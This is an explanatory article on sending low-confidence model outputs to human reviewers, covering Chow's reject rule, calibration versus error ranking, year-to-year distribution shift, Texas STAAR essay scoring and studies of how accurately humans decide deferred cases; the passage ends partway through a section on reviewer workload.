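# Sending low-confidence cases to humans: does it raise accuracy when models are miscalibrated or the data change from year to year?

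## How confidence-based deferral works and what can change between years

Confidence-based deferral divides decisions between a model and people. For each case, the model produces an output and a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. The system keeps high-confidence outputs and sends the other cases to a human, whose decision replaces the model's. Researchers also study this arrangement as "reject option", "selective classification" and "learning to defer", and some large exam programmes already use it.

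In Texas, for example, an automated engine from the testing company Cambium Assessment scores every short answer and essay that pupils write for the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and language arts papers, any response scored with confidence below the 10th percentile then goes to a human marker, who does not see the engine's score and whose own score is final.

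Cambium estimates confidence with a small, separate model. Cambium sets aside some responses that have both an engine score and a human score, and fits a probit regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) to predict whether the two match. Essays have no answer key, so an engine score counts as correct if it matches the final human score.

According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), many low-confidence responses lie on the border between two score points. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, calls this ambiguity and distinguishes it from novelty, where a case resembles nothing in the model's training data. A model can be confidently wrong about a novel case, so a confidence threshold alone may miss it. Texas sends some novel cases to humans regardless of confidence,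 because its scoring engine flags responses with too many unfamiliar words. It also sends about a tenth of responses, chosen at random, to humans as a check. The deferral rate excludes both routes because it counts only cases sent to humans because of low confidence.

### The rule, and Chow's argument for it

Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the model's output on case $i$, $c_i$ its confidence, $m_i$ the decision a human would make, and $t$ the threshold. The final decision is

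$$d_i = \begin{cases} \hat{y}_i & \text{if } c_i \ge t \quad \text{(accept)} \\ m_i & \text{if } c_i < t \quad \text{(defer)} \end{cases}$$

As Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) point out in *GLiDE*, the caller applies the threshold after the model has run, so an operator can change it without retraining the model. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" is different, because its reluctance to answer comes from training.

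The classic argument for a threshold comes from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose a wrong output has a loss of 1, a correct output has a loss of 0, and a rejection has a loss of $k$. If an output has probability $p$ of being correct, keeping it has an expected loss of $1-p$, so rejecting it gives a lower expected loss whenever $p < 1-k$.

With $k = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.8. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, use the same threshold to show that the rule works as long as confidence falls on the correct side of it. Whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference, because both are above 0.8. The argument also applies to errors of unequal size, which matters in marking, where a score two points out is worse than a score one point out. In the general form in *A Connection Between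 Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the rule is to reject when the expected loss reaches the cost of rejecting.

Chow's argument makes two assumptions that rarely hold in practice. The first is that $p$ is the true probability. An operator has only the model's estimate, and the rule does badly when that estimate is far off, a warning that *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits to Fumera and colleagues. The second is that every rejection carries the same penalty, whatever happens to the case afterwards. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) treat Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decision-maker is always right. Human markers make mistakes, and deferral can lower accuracy if they do worse than the model on the cases they receive.

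### Four measures

Take $N$ cases with correct outputs $y_i$, and write $\#\{\cdot\}$ for the number of cases that meet a condition. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and the deferral rate is the remainder:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{c_i \ge t\}}{N}, \qquad \text{deferral rate} = \frac{\#\{c_i < t\}}{N} = 1 - \text{coverage}$$

The error rate on accepted cases looks only at outputs that stand without review:

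$$\text{error rate on accepted cases} = \frac{\#\{c_i \ge t \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \ne y_i\}}{\#\{c_i \ge t\}}$$

Overall accuracy counts both decision-makers:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \frac{\#\{c_i \ge t \text{ and } \hat{y}_i = y_i\} + \#\{c_i < t \text{ and } m_i = y_i\}}{N}$$

Suppose an engine scores 1,000 answers. It accepts its own score for 900 of them, of which 45 are wrong, and sends the other 100 to human markers, who score 80 correctly. Coverage is 90%, the deferral rate is 10%, and the error rate on accepted cases is 5%. Overall accuracy is (855 + 80)/1,000, or 93.5%.

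Raising the threshold $t$ usually lowers the error rate on accepted cases, and it either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. Plotting this error rate against coverage as $t$ varies gives what *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls the error-reject curve.

An operator can read coverage and the deferral rate from the system's logs. The error rate on accepted cases is harder to measure because it requires correct outputs for cases that no human would otherwise check. Texas's random tenth helps because it sends some confidently scored cases to a human marker too.

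### Calibration is not error ranking

Confidence scores can be judged separately on calibration and error ranking. Calibration is how closely a confidence score matches the share of outputs with that score that are correct. Under the strict definition in Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), exactly 70% of outputs with confidence 0.7 are correct, and the same holds at every other level. Error ranking is how consistently wrong outputs receive lower confidence than correct ones, whatever the scores themselves are.

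Here are two invented models that give the same outputs on ten cases, seven right and three wrong, and differ only in their confidence.

| Case | Output | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 6 | right | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 7 | right | 0.93 | 0.70 |
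| 8 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Model A is badly overconfident. Its confidence is at least 0.90 on all ten cases, but it is right on only seven. Its three errors have lower confidence than its correct answers, however, so a threshold of 0.93 defers only the errors. Model B is calibrated, but it gives all ten cases the same confidence, which makes its confidence useless for picking out errors. An operator who can defer only three cases has to choose them at random and will catch 0.9 errors on average.

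Chow's threshold is 0.80 under his assumption that a deferral carries a penalty of 0.2, with nothing added afterward, compared with 1 for an error. At that threshold, Model A accepts all ten cases and makes three errors, for a total penalty of 3. Model B defers all ten, for a total of 2, which is the lowest possible using its confidence scores. Raising the threshold to 0.93 would have reduced Model A's total to 0.6. An operator can therefore correct for poor calibration by moving the threshold, but no threshold works well when the confidence scores rank cases poorly.

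Rabanser and Papernot also give the maximum accuracy on accepted cases that any ranking can achieve. If a model is right on a share $a$ of all cases, this maximum is 1 when coverage is at most $a$, and $a$ divided by coverage when coverage is higher. Model A reaches the maximum at every level of coverage. At 80% coverage, for example, it gets seven of eight accepted cases right, or 87.5%. Model B's accuracy on accepted cases stays at 70% on average, however many cases it defers.

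The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts cases into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

With bins 0.1 wide, all of model A's cases fall in one bin, with accuracy 0.70 and mean confidence 0.945, so its ECE is 0.245. Model B's ECE is zero. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and model A's would be 0.301 if each of its cases had its own bin. ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence ranks the cases, since model B gets a perfect score without ranking its cases perfectly.

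Texas's percentiles, by contrast, rank responses by confidence but don't give the probability that a score is right. A cut-off at the 10th percentile therefore determines roughly how many responses go to human markers, but not how many errors remain among the rest.

### Recalibration methods

Recalibration fits a correction to the confidence on labelled data and leaves the model alone. Three methods are common:

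- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve, with two parameters, that turns the model's score into a probability.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that may take any shape so long as it never goes down as the model's confidence goes up.
- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number $T$ before converting them to probabilities, so that with two options and a raw-score gap of 2, moving from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ takes the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73.

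These methods mostly rescale confidence scores without changing their order, so they do little to improve error ranking. If an operator always defers the lowest tenth, a correction that preserves order leaves the same cases in that tenth, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such corrections cannot close the gap to the ceiling. Small exceptions occur when isotonic regression gives the same score to cases that used to have different scores, or when temperature scaling slightly reorders cases with more than two options.

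Recalibration would be enough for model A. Isotonic regression on those ten cases would map the confidence scores of the seven right outputs to 1 and those of the three wrong ones to 0, so a threshold of 0.80 would separate them perfectly, at least on the cases used to fit it. Recalibrating model B would only replace 0.70 with another number shared by all ten cases, so no threshold could separate its right outputs from its wrong ones.

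### What changes from one year to the next

The discussion so far has treated the cases as a single pool. In practice, someone fits the model, the correction and the threshold on one year's cases and uses them on another's. Any difference between the two sets of cases is distribution shift. The standard taxonomy comes from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, and *Shift Happens* (2021) describes it in terms of which probabilities change. Here, $x$ is the input as the engine reads it and $y$ is the correct output.

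**Different inputs.** Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. Texas usually releases its questions after using them, so each year's pupils answer new questions and write about different things, even where the standard for a good answer stays the same. The deferral rate can change just because the new questions draw more borderline answers, and the error rate can change with it. Texas computes its percentiles on held-back responses, so the share of another population that falls below the 10th percentile may not be a tenth.

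Calibration can fail even if each input still has the same chance of each score, because calibration is an average over all the cases that share a confidence, and the mix of those cases can change. Suppose half the answers at confidence 0.90 are short ones that the engine gets right 98% of the time, and half are long ones that it gets right 82% of the time. The average accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence. If a new question raises the share of long answers at that confidence to 80%, average accuracy there drops to 85.2%, though the engine's accuracy on each type is unchanged. Error ranking may also worsen, mainly where the new answers are novel in Hendrickx and colleagues' sense and the engine has little basis for scoring them.

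**Different proportions of outcomes.** Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in $P(y)$ with $P(x \mid y)$ fixed. A weaker cohort is the exam version: more answers deserve zero, but zero-score answers look the way they always did. This disturbs calibration by plain arithmetic. Take a one-point question and a pattern of features that appears in 20% of the answers worth 1 and 10% of those worth 0. If half of all answers deserve the point, an answer with this pattern deserves it with probability

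$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.67,$$

and the engine awards it. If only 30% of the next cohort's answers deserve the point, the same sum gives 0.06/0.13, or 0.46. The engine goes on awarding the point at confidence 0.67 and is now wrong more often than right. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) has the medical parallel: in a pandemic, the same symptoms point to the disease with a higher probability than before.

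The odds of deserving the point are multiplied by the same factor (3/7 here) for every pattern, so answers keep their order by likelihood of error within the group the engine scores 1 and within the group it scores 0. The correct order across the two groups changes, so the error ranking of the whole pool can get worse. The deferral rate can rise or fall, depending on whether weak answers are harder or easier to score than strong ones.

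A weaker cohort can reasonably be called covariate shift if the engine takes in everything a marker does, since a marker gives the same text the same score whoever wrote it. This argument is weaker for an engine that works from measured features such as spelling, syntax and vocabulary, because two answers can share those features and deserve different scores. The definitions of the types of shift also overlap unless one adds a further condition. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) does this by requiring that $P(x \mid y)$ also change under covariate shift.

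In **concept shift**, the inputs keep their distribution, but the relation between input and correct output, $P(y \mid x)$, changes. For example, the agency revises the rubric or markers become stricter, so an answer that earned 2 last year earns 1 this year. Suppose the new rubric requires a quotation from the passage. Fluent essays without one used to get full marks, and the engine still gives them full marks with high confidence. Its errors are now among its most confident outputs, so calibration, error ranking and the error rate on accepted cases can all worsen at once.

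The deferral rate does not change, because confidence depends only on the input and the inputs have not changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that without the correct outputs, the data before and after such a shift can look identical. An operator who watches only the deferral rate would therefore see no sign of the shift.

In practice these changes happen together, and operators cannot tell from an engine's logs whether a question was harder or the cohort was weaker. Texas deals with this by refitting its models. The engine starts the testing window with models that Cambium fitted on field-test responses from an earlier year. Once human scores on the random sample come in, Cambium refits every model on the current responses and rescores everything, so that the scores reflect how pupils write and how markers mark in that administration.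 This requires a steady supply of new human scores during the testing window. An operator without one has to rely on last year's model and threshold, and on whatever correction last year's labels supported.

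## Working out when deferral raises overall accuracy

Deferral changes the final decision only in cases sent to humans, so its effect on overall accuracy comes only from those cases. Two lines of algebra give the size of that effect.

Write $r$ for the deferral rate and $M$ for the model's accuracy on all cases. Let $M_{\text{acc}}$ and $M_{\text{def}}$ be its accuracy on accepted and deferred cases, and $H_{\text{def}}$ the humans' accuracy on deferred cases. Overall accuracy $A$ and the accuracy of the model alone are

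$$A = (1-r)\,M_{\text{acc}} + r\,H_{\text{def}}, \qquad M = (1-r)\,M_{\text{acc}} + r\,M_{\text{def}}$$

The accepted cases contribute the same amount to both, so subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$A = M + r\,(H_{\text{def}} - M_{\text{def}})$$

The identity needs no assumption about calibration, error ranking or the threshold, which matter only through the four quantities on the right. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, prove the same result by treating deferral like a medical treatment. The bracket is the average effect of deferral on the deferred cases, and multiplying it by the share of cases deferred gives the change in overall accuracy. They point out that evaluations normally report only this product. A one-point gain could therefore be a 10-point advantage on a tenth of the cases or a 2-point advantage on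 half of them.

Since $r$ is positive whenever anything goes to a human, deferral raises overall accuracy exactly when $H_{\text{def}} > M_{\text{def}}$, meaning that the human is more accurate than the model on the deferred cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) states this as a proposition about EcoTrust, its framework for deciding which river-temperature predictions an expert should review. Deferral can therefore raise accuracy even if the human is less accurate than the model over all cases, or lower it even if the human is more accurate overall.

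The break-even is usually lower than the model's overall accuracy, because low-confidence cases tend to be the ones the model gets wrong. EcoTrust is an exception, with a break-even of 93.05% on a river where the model was right on 92.7% of all days. Its rule also weighs how serious an error would be, so it defers many days on which the model is probably right.

### One good year and two bad ones

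In this invented example, an exam engine marks 1,000 answers a year. In year 1 it marks 90% of them correctly, and the confidence threshold sends 200 to human markers. In year 2 the questions are new, the engine's accuracy drops to 84%, and the threshold stays the same. The next two columns show two possibilities for the confidence scores in year 2.

| Per 1,000 answers | Year 1 | Year 2, overconfident | Year 2, error ranking lost |
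|---|---|---|---|
| Engine right, with no deferral | 900 | 840 | 840 |
| Deferred | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Engine right on deferred answers | 130 (65%) | 48 (60%) | 168 (84%) |
| Humans right on deferred answers | 170 (85%) | 68 (85%) | 170 (85%) |
| Final scores right | 940 | 860 | 842 |
| Accuracy on accepted answers | 96.25% | 86.1% | 84% |

In year 1 the identity gives 0.90 + 0.20 × (0.85 − 0.65), or 94%.

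If the engine becomes overconfident, fewer answers fall below the old threshold, and only 8% go to markers. The markers' advantage on deferred answers grows from 20 points to 25, but it applies to fewer than half as many answers, so deferral adds 2 points to overall accuracy instead of 4. Someone who checked only the deferred answers would think the policy had improved.

If the engine's confidence no longer ranks answers by their risk of error, the workload still looks normal, with markers receiving 200 of every 1,000 answers and scoring 85% of them correctly. But the deferred answers are now no harder for the engine than the rest, so the marker accuracy needed to break even rises from 65% to 84%. Deferral then adds only two correct scores per thousand answers. If markers scored 80% correctly instead, deferral would lose eight, and overall accuracy would be 83.2%.

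A complete loss of ranking is an extreme case, but Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, found a nearly complete one in film recommendations. Doku shows that accuracy on accepted cases never falls as the threshold rises, provided that no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it taken together. Doku then tested a confidence signal that counts past observations on data from a later period. Accuracy fell at three steps of the threshold, the same number as when the system held back cases at random. With signals based on recency or on disagreement among several models, accuracy fell at one or two steps.

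An operator who says "deferral still works" might mean that it beats the engine alone or that it keeps accuracy at last year's level. In the example's overconfident year, deferral beats the engine alone, 86% to 84%, but accuracy is still 8 points below last year's 94%. Of those 8 points, 6 come from the engine's lower accuracy and 2 from deferral adding less than it did last year.

Deferral would have to add 10 points to bring overall accuracy back to 94% when the engine is 84% right, but a policy that defers 8% of answers can add at most 8. Even with perfect markers, overall accuracy would be only 87.2% in the overconfident year and, by coincidence, also 87.2% in the case where the ranking is lost. Deferring more answers would help in the overconfident year if the ranking still holds. If the operator moves the threshold until it again catches the least confident fifth, and the engine is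 again 65% right on those answers, overall accuracy rises to 88%. Deferral then adds its full 4 points again, but it doesn't make up for the 6 points the engine lost.

### Two more comparisons: humans alone and random deferral

The model alone is the natural baseline for someone who already relies on the model. A programme that used to mark everything by hand has a different one. If $H$ is human accuracy on all cases and $H_{\text{acc}}$ is human accuracy on accepted cases, the same subtraction gives

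$$A - H = (1-r)\,(M_{\text{acc}} - H_{\text{acc}})$$

Deferral is more accurate than humans alone when the model is more accurate than humans on the accepted cases. Suppose the markers would get 90% of the accepted answers right. Humans alone would then score 89% in year 1, compared with 94% with deferral. In the overconfident year, humans alone would score 89.6%, compared with 86% with deferral. Deferral would still be more accurate than the engine alone that year, but less accurate than the markers alone, though marking everything by hand would take 12.5 times as much human work. An operator can make this comparison only by having humans decide some accepted cases, which is one use of a random audit sample.

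On two of the datasets that Palomba and colleagues studied, deferring a tenth of cases to humans raised accuracy more than deferring all of them. They tried seven deferral methods, most of which learn where to defer, and analysed the most accurate one on each dataset. For small photographs of everyday objects, humans were about 26.5 points more accurate than the model on the deferred tenth. Multiplying that difference by the share deferred gives an overall gain of about 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 when humans judged every photograph. For hate speech, the gains were about 3.0 points from deferring a tenth of cases and 1.9 from deferring all of them. For photographs of galaxies, humans were less accurate than the model on the deferred cases once more than 30% of cases were deferred, and at 10% or 20% their apparent advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

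Random deferral is a third baseline. An operator who picked cases by lottery would get, on average,

$$M + r\,(H - M),$$

which is the straight line between the model alone and humans alone that *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses as its baseline. In year 1, with humans at 89% overall, a lottery at the same 20% rate would give 89.8%. The other 4.2 points come from the confidence scores, which pick out answers where the markers have more to add. With the ranking lost, and markers 85% right on all answers, a lottery gives 84.2%, exactly what the threshold gives.

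Doing better than random deferral shows that the confidence scores help identify errors, but not that deferral was worthwhile. *System Switch* (2026) tests fast models that choose commands and pass the 30% on which they are least confident to a slower reasoning model. It measures error ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A fast model with an AUROC of 0.89 gained 15 points over random deferral, one with 0.77 gained 5, and two with about 0.6 gained nothing.

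For the best of these, accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.75, so by the identity the reasoning model was about 63 points more accurate than the other model on the cases it received. On held-out data, however, the combination was 5 points more accurate than the better of the two models alone, with an interval from −12 to 11, so the reasoning model might have done as well by itself. Deferral reliably achieved roughly the reasoning model's accuracy with less than a third of the calls to it.

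### Why the least confident cases are not always the best to defer

If the model has probability $p_i$ of being right on case $i$ and a human has probability $q_i$, deferring that case adds $q_i - p_i$ to the expected number of right decisions, whatever happens to the other cases. The best policy therefore defers every case where $q_i > p_i$, whereas a confidence threshold uses only $p_i$. If humans have time for only $k$ of these cases, the best policy defers the $k$ with the largest difference. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that when deferral also carries a penalty, the best rule defers when the difference exceeds that penalty.

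Suppose markers have time for 100 more answers and can choose between two groups of 100. Answers in the first group fall between two score points, where the rubric is vague, and the engine scores 55% of them correctly while markers score 57% correctly. In the second group, pupils make a sound argument in unusual words, and the engine is right on 75% and markers on 95%. A confidence threshold would send markers the borderline answers and gain 2 correct scores, whereas sending the unusual ones would gain 20. Exam programmes have some reason to worry about this, because many of the low-confidence responses in Texas are borderline, and markers may well find those hard too.

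Deferral can raise overall accuracy even if humans do no better than the model on some of the deferred cases. In year 1, the engine was right on 65% of the 200 deferred answers and the markers on 85%. Those averages could arise if the engine were right on 50% of the 100 least confident answers and 80% of the other 100, while the markers were right on 90% and 80%. All 40 extra correct scores would then come from the first 100. Palomba and colleagues therefore also estimate the humans' advantage at the threshold. If it is positive, deferring slightly more cases would raise accuracy. If it is negative, the policy already defers too many.

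Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied deferral using real doctors' decisions about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease diagnosed from photographs of the retina. They ranked the photographs by expected human error minus expected algorithm error. Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm alone 4%, while dividing the photographs between them reduced it to about 3.5%. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but predicting the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors separately did better. Some of the improvement came from using the doctors' freed time to have several of them judge each remaining photograph, which raises $H_{\text{def}}$ separately from the choice of which cases to defer.

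Nobody can compute the ideal rule exactly, because it requires knowing the human's chance of being right on each case. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a deferral rule's estimate of human accuracy need not be exact, but it must separate the cases where the human is better from those where the model is. The more specific the human's expertise, the finer that estimate must be, until it contains enough of the human's knowledge to replace her.

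A doctor may know things that are not in the data. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group of patients with similar scans. The doctor has treated half of them before and is right on 95% of those, but on only 60% of the others. Her average is 77.5%, so the best rule that uses only the scans leaves every case to the model and gets 80% right. A rule that also used her patient list would defer half the cases and get 87.5% right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that no rule limited to the model's inputs can close this kind of gap.

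### When confidence is enough, and when it fails

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a confidence threshold achieves the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate if two ways of sorting cases give the same order. One sorts cases by the model's chance of being right, and the other by how far that chance exceeds the second decision-maker's, here the human's.

The simplest way to meet the condition is a second decision-maker who is equally accurate on every case, such as Chow's perfect one. The condition also holds when human accuracy falls on hard cases, as long as it falls less than the model's. If the model's accuracy drops from 95% on easy answers to 60% on hard ones, and markers' accuracy drops from 97% to 85%, the markers' advantage grows from 2 points to 25, so the threshold sends them the answers where they help most. If markers' accuracy instead drops to 55% on the hard answers,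 they are 5 points less accurate than the model on the answers the threshold sends them.

Like Chow's argument, the result uses the model's true probability of being right, so an operator's estimate of that probability must at least rank cases in the same order. A system that ranks cases correctly can still defer too many of them if its threshold is badly set.

Jitkrittum and colleagues then tested three situations that break the condition, using image classifiers as both decision-makers:

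- **A specialist.** They trained the first model on all the categories of a large photo collection, and the second on every dog picture plus a varying share of the rest. When the second model had seen all the pictures, confidence worked about as well as anything. When it had seen only 2% or 4% of the pictures without dogs, confidence kept sending it things other than dogs.
- **Noisy labels.** They gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. The first model had low confidence on those categories, so the threshold deferred them, but the second model did no better there and the deferrals went to waste.
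- **Distribution shift.** They trained both models on 500 images each of some categories and only 50 of the others, and tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger second model coped better with the rare categories. A confidence threshold makes no use of that fact, and it fell behind.

In all three, a small network trained on held-out data to predict where the second model was likely to be right and the first wrong did better than confidence at choosing which cases to defer. In one version of the dog experiment, however, the second model's strengths were harder to predict. The learned rule fitted its training data closely but did badly on new pictures, although it had only two small hidden layers. If the second model's errors are unpredictable, a learned rule can do little better than confidence.

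Each situation could plausibly arise with human markers. A marker may know one text better than another, a vague rubric may make a case equally uncertain for the engine and the marker, and a new question may be much harder for the engine than for the marker. The last would favour deferral overall, but most strongly on the new material, whether or not the engine's confidence dropped there.

### A calibrated model that lost accuracy by deferring

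In a recent test, the condition failed for a well-calibrated model. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of randomised trials and answer whether an outcome significantly increased, significantly decreased or did neither. On 1,218 test questions it was right 92.69% of the time, with an expected calibration error of only 0.017. Li then passed its least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general-purpose model not trained on the task. Gemma alone was right 87.52% of the time. Because the second decision-maker here is a model, the figures don't measure how well human reviewers would do, but the identity still applies.

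Multiplying each accuracy by 1,218 gives the number of right answers, and dividing the change in that number by the number of questions deferred gives Gemma's advantage on those questions.

| Deferred | Overall accuracy | Random deferral, expected | Change in right answers | Gemma's advantage on deferred questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9269 | 0.9269 | 0 | – |
| 10% (121) | 0.9335 | 0.9218 | +8 | +6.6 points |
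| 20% (243) | 0.9171 | 0.9166 | −12 | −4.9 points |
| 30% (365) | 0.8966 | 0.9114 | −37 | −10.1 points |
| 50% (609) | 0.8768 | 0.9011 | −61 | −10.0 points |

When 20% of cases were deferred, the small model made 25 errors on the 975 answers it kept, so it was right on 179 of the 243 it deferred, or 73.7%. That is the break-even: deferral raises overall accuracy only if the second decision-maker does better than 73.7% on those same cases. Gemma was right on 167 of them, or 68.7%, so deferring to it lowered overall accuracy. Gemma's accuracy across all cases was 87.5%, well above the break-even, so a second decision-maker's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether deferral will help.

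Deferring 10% of cases raised the number of correct answers by eight. Li does not claim this as an improvement and computed no interval for the difference from the small model alone. The interval for the combined accuracy, 0.9160 to 0.9492, includes the small model's 0.9269. The losses at higher deferral rates are much larger, and at 30% and 50%, choosing cases by confidence did worse than choosing them at random.

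That last result looks odd because the small model's confidence ranks its errors well, and its most confident 35% of answers contained no errors. But on the questions where the small model had low confidence, Gemma did even worse. Gemma had 63 fewer right answers over the whole test, and 61 of those came from the half where the small model was less confident. Deferring by confidence therefore sent Gemma nearly all the questions on which it was weaker, whereas deferring at random would have sent it only half of them.

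A perfect rule for choosing which questions to defer would have raised accuracy to 0.9573, because Gemma correctly answered 37 questions that the small model got wrong. Gemma also got 100 questions wrong that the small model answered correctly. A rule that Li fitted on validation data did no better than selecting by confidence at any deferral rate. Deferring the questions on which Gemma was most confident kept accuracy between 0.9245 and 0.9269 at every rate. This avoided most of the loss in accuracy, but it never beat the small model alone and required running Gemma on every question. Li had already decided to release the model without deferral because an earlier version had also done worse when it deferred to Gemma.

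## Measuring how well humans decide the deferred cases

An operator needs to know reviewers' accuracy on the deferred cases to tell whether it exceeds the break-even. The available figure usually measures something else, such as markers' accuracy in training or doctors' accuracy across all patients. It often overstates accuracy on the deferred cases, because cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too.

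Humans can be much less accurate on deferred cases than on cases overall. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used motion-triggered camera photographs from the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. A model judged whether each photograph contained an animal, and the system deferred the roughly 1% with middling scores. On the photographs used to tune this rule, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The researchers then showed deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online, who were right 58.4% of the time when given no information about the model. Guessing would give 50%.

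Some of that drop has nothing to do with difficulty. The recruits were not the original volunteers, and the researchers chose 80 deferred photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. In the full set of 1,297 deferred photographs, the model was right on 57.7%. When they could not see the model's answer, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Weighting those two figures to match the full set gives

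$$0.577 \times 66.3\% + 0.423 \times 50.5\% = 59.6\%,$$

about 2 points better than the model. An operator who had used 96.1% would have expected an advantage of 38 points.

### Telling reviewers that the system deferred

Bondi and colleagues mainly tested whether what reviewers are told affects how well they decide. Each participant judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions: told the model's prediction, told that the model had deferred, told both, or told neither. The table shows how often participants were right. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the researchers' reported averages.

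| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of the deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told of the deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, though the researchers did not record how long anyone spent. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy, whether or not they knew it had deferred. The researchers doubt that either effect would hold for other data or more expert reviewers. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when told of the deferral, but their results differed in other ways.

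*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Most were physicians, and the rest were mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each read the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they rated from 0 to 100 the likelihood that each of three conditions was contributing: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A rating of 50 or more counted as a diagnosis. They then chose among antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. At least four physicians had independently reviewed each patient's record to determine the correct diagnoses.

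The clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's prediction for every condition and 134 to see only the reliable predictions. In place of each unreliable prediction, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians in this group first had to pass a check that they understood this to mean the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

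No confidence rule chose which predictions to withhold. The researchers picked 28 of the 135 by hand, and the model was right on only 10% of these, compared with 91% of the others. The study therefore says nothing about how well a threshold finds errors, and with a break-even of 10% almost any clinician would beat the model. It does isolate how people respond to an abstention. These are the results for the 28 hand-picked predictions:

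| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses right | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment decisions right | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Treatment given without need | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Without AI, clinicians were right on 80% of the other 107 diagnoses, so the hand-picked ones were harder for them too. Seeing the model's wrong answers lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, and withholding those answers reversed most of the loss.

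Diagnostic accuracy changed little, from 66% to 64%, but this hid a change in the kinds of error. Clinicians who knew the model had abstained made fewer false diagnoses than clinicians without AI, but missed more real ones. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant, but the 35% relative rise in missed treatments was.

Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations. Clinicians may have read the abstention as a hint that the condition was absent, despite the check. They also still saw the model's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have brought those conditions to mind more easily. The second explanation would not apply to an exam engine that withholds its only score. The cases with no AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the difference between them and the later cases. The comparison between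 showing and withholding predictions is sounder because it rests on random assignment.

In both experiments, wrong predictions misled people. The message itself made people more accurate in one experiment but more inclined to miss things in the other. An operator can't assume that either figure applies to its own case, so it needs to measure each type of error as well as overall accuracy.

### The mix of cases and the workload

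Reviewers' accuracy also depends on the mix of cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Smooth galaxies made up half of the batch for one group, 90% for another and 10% for a third. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even batch, 62% in the batch that was 90% smooth and 79% in the batch that was 10% smooth. Overall accuracy was 75% in the even batch and about 65% in the other two.

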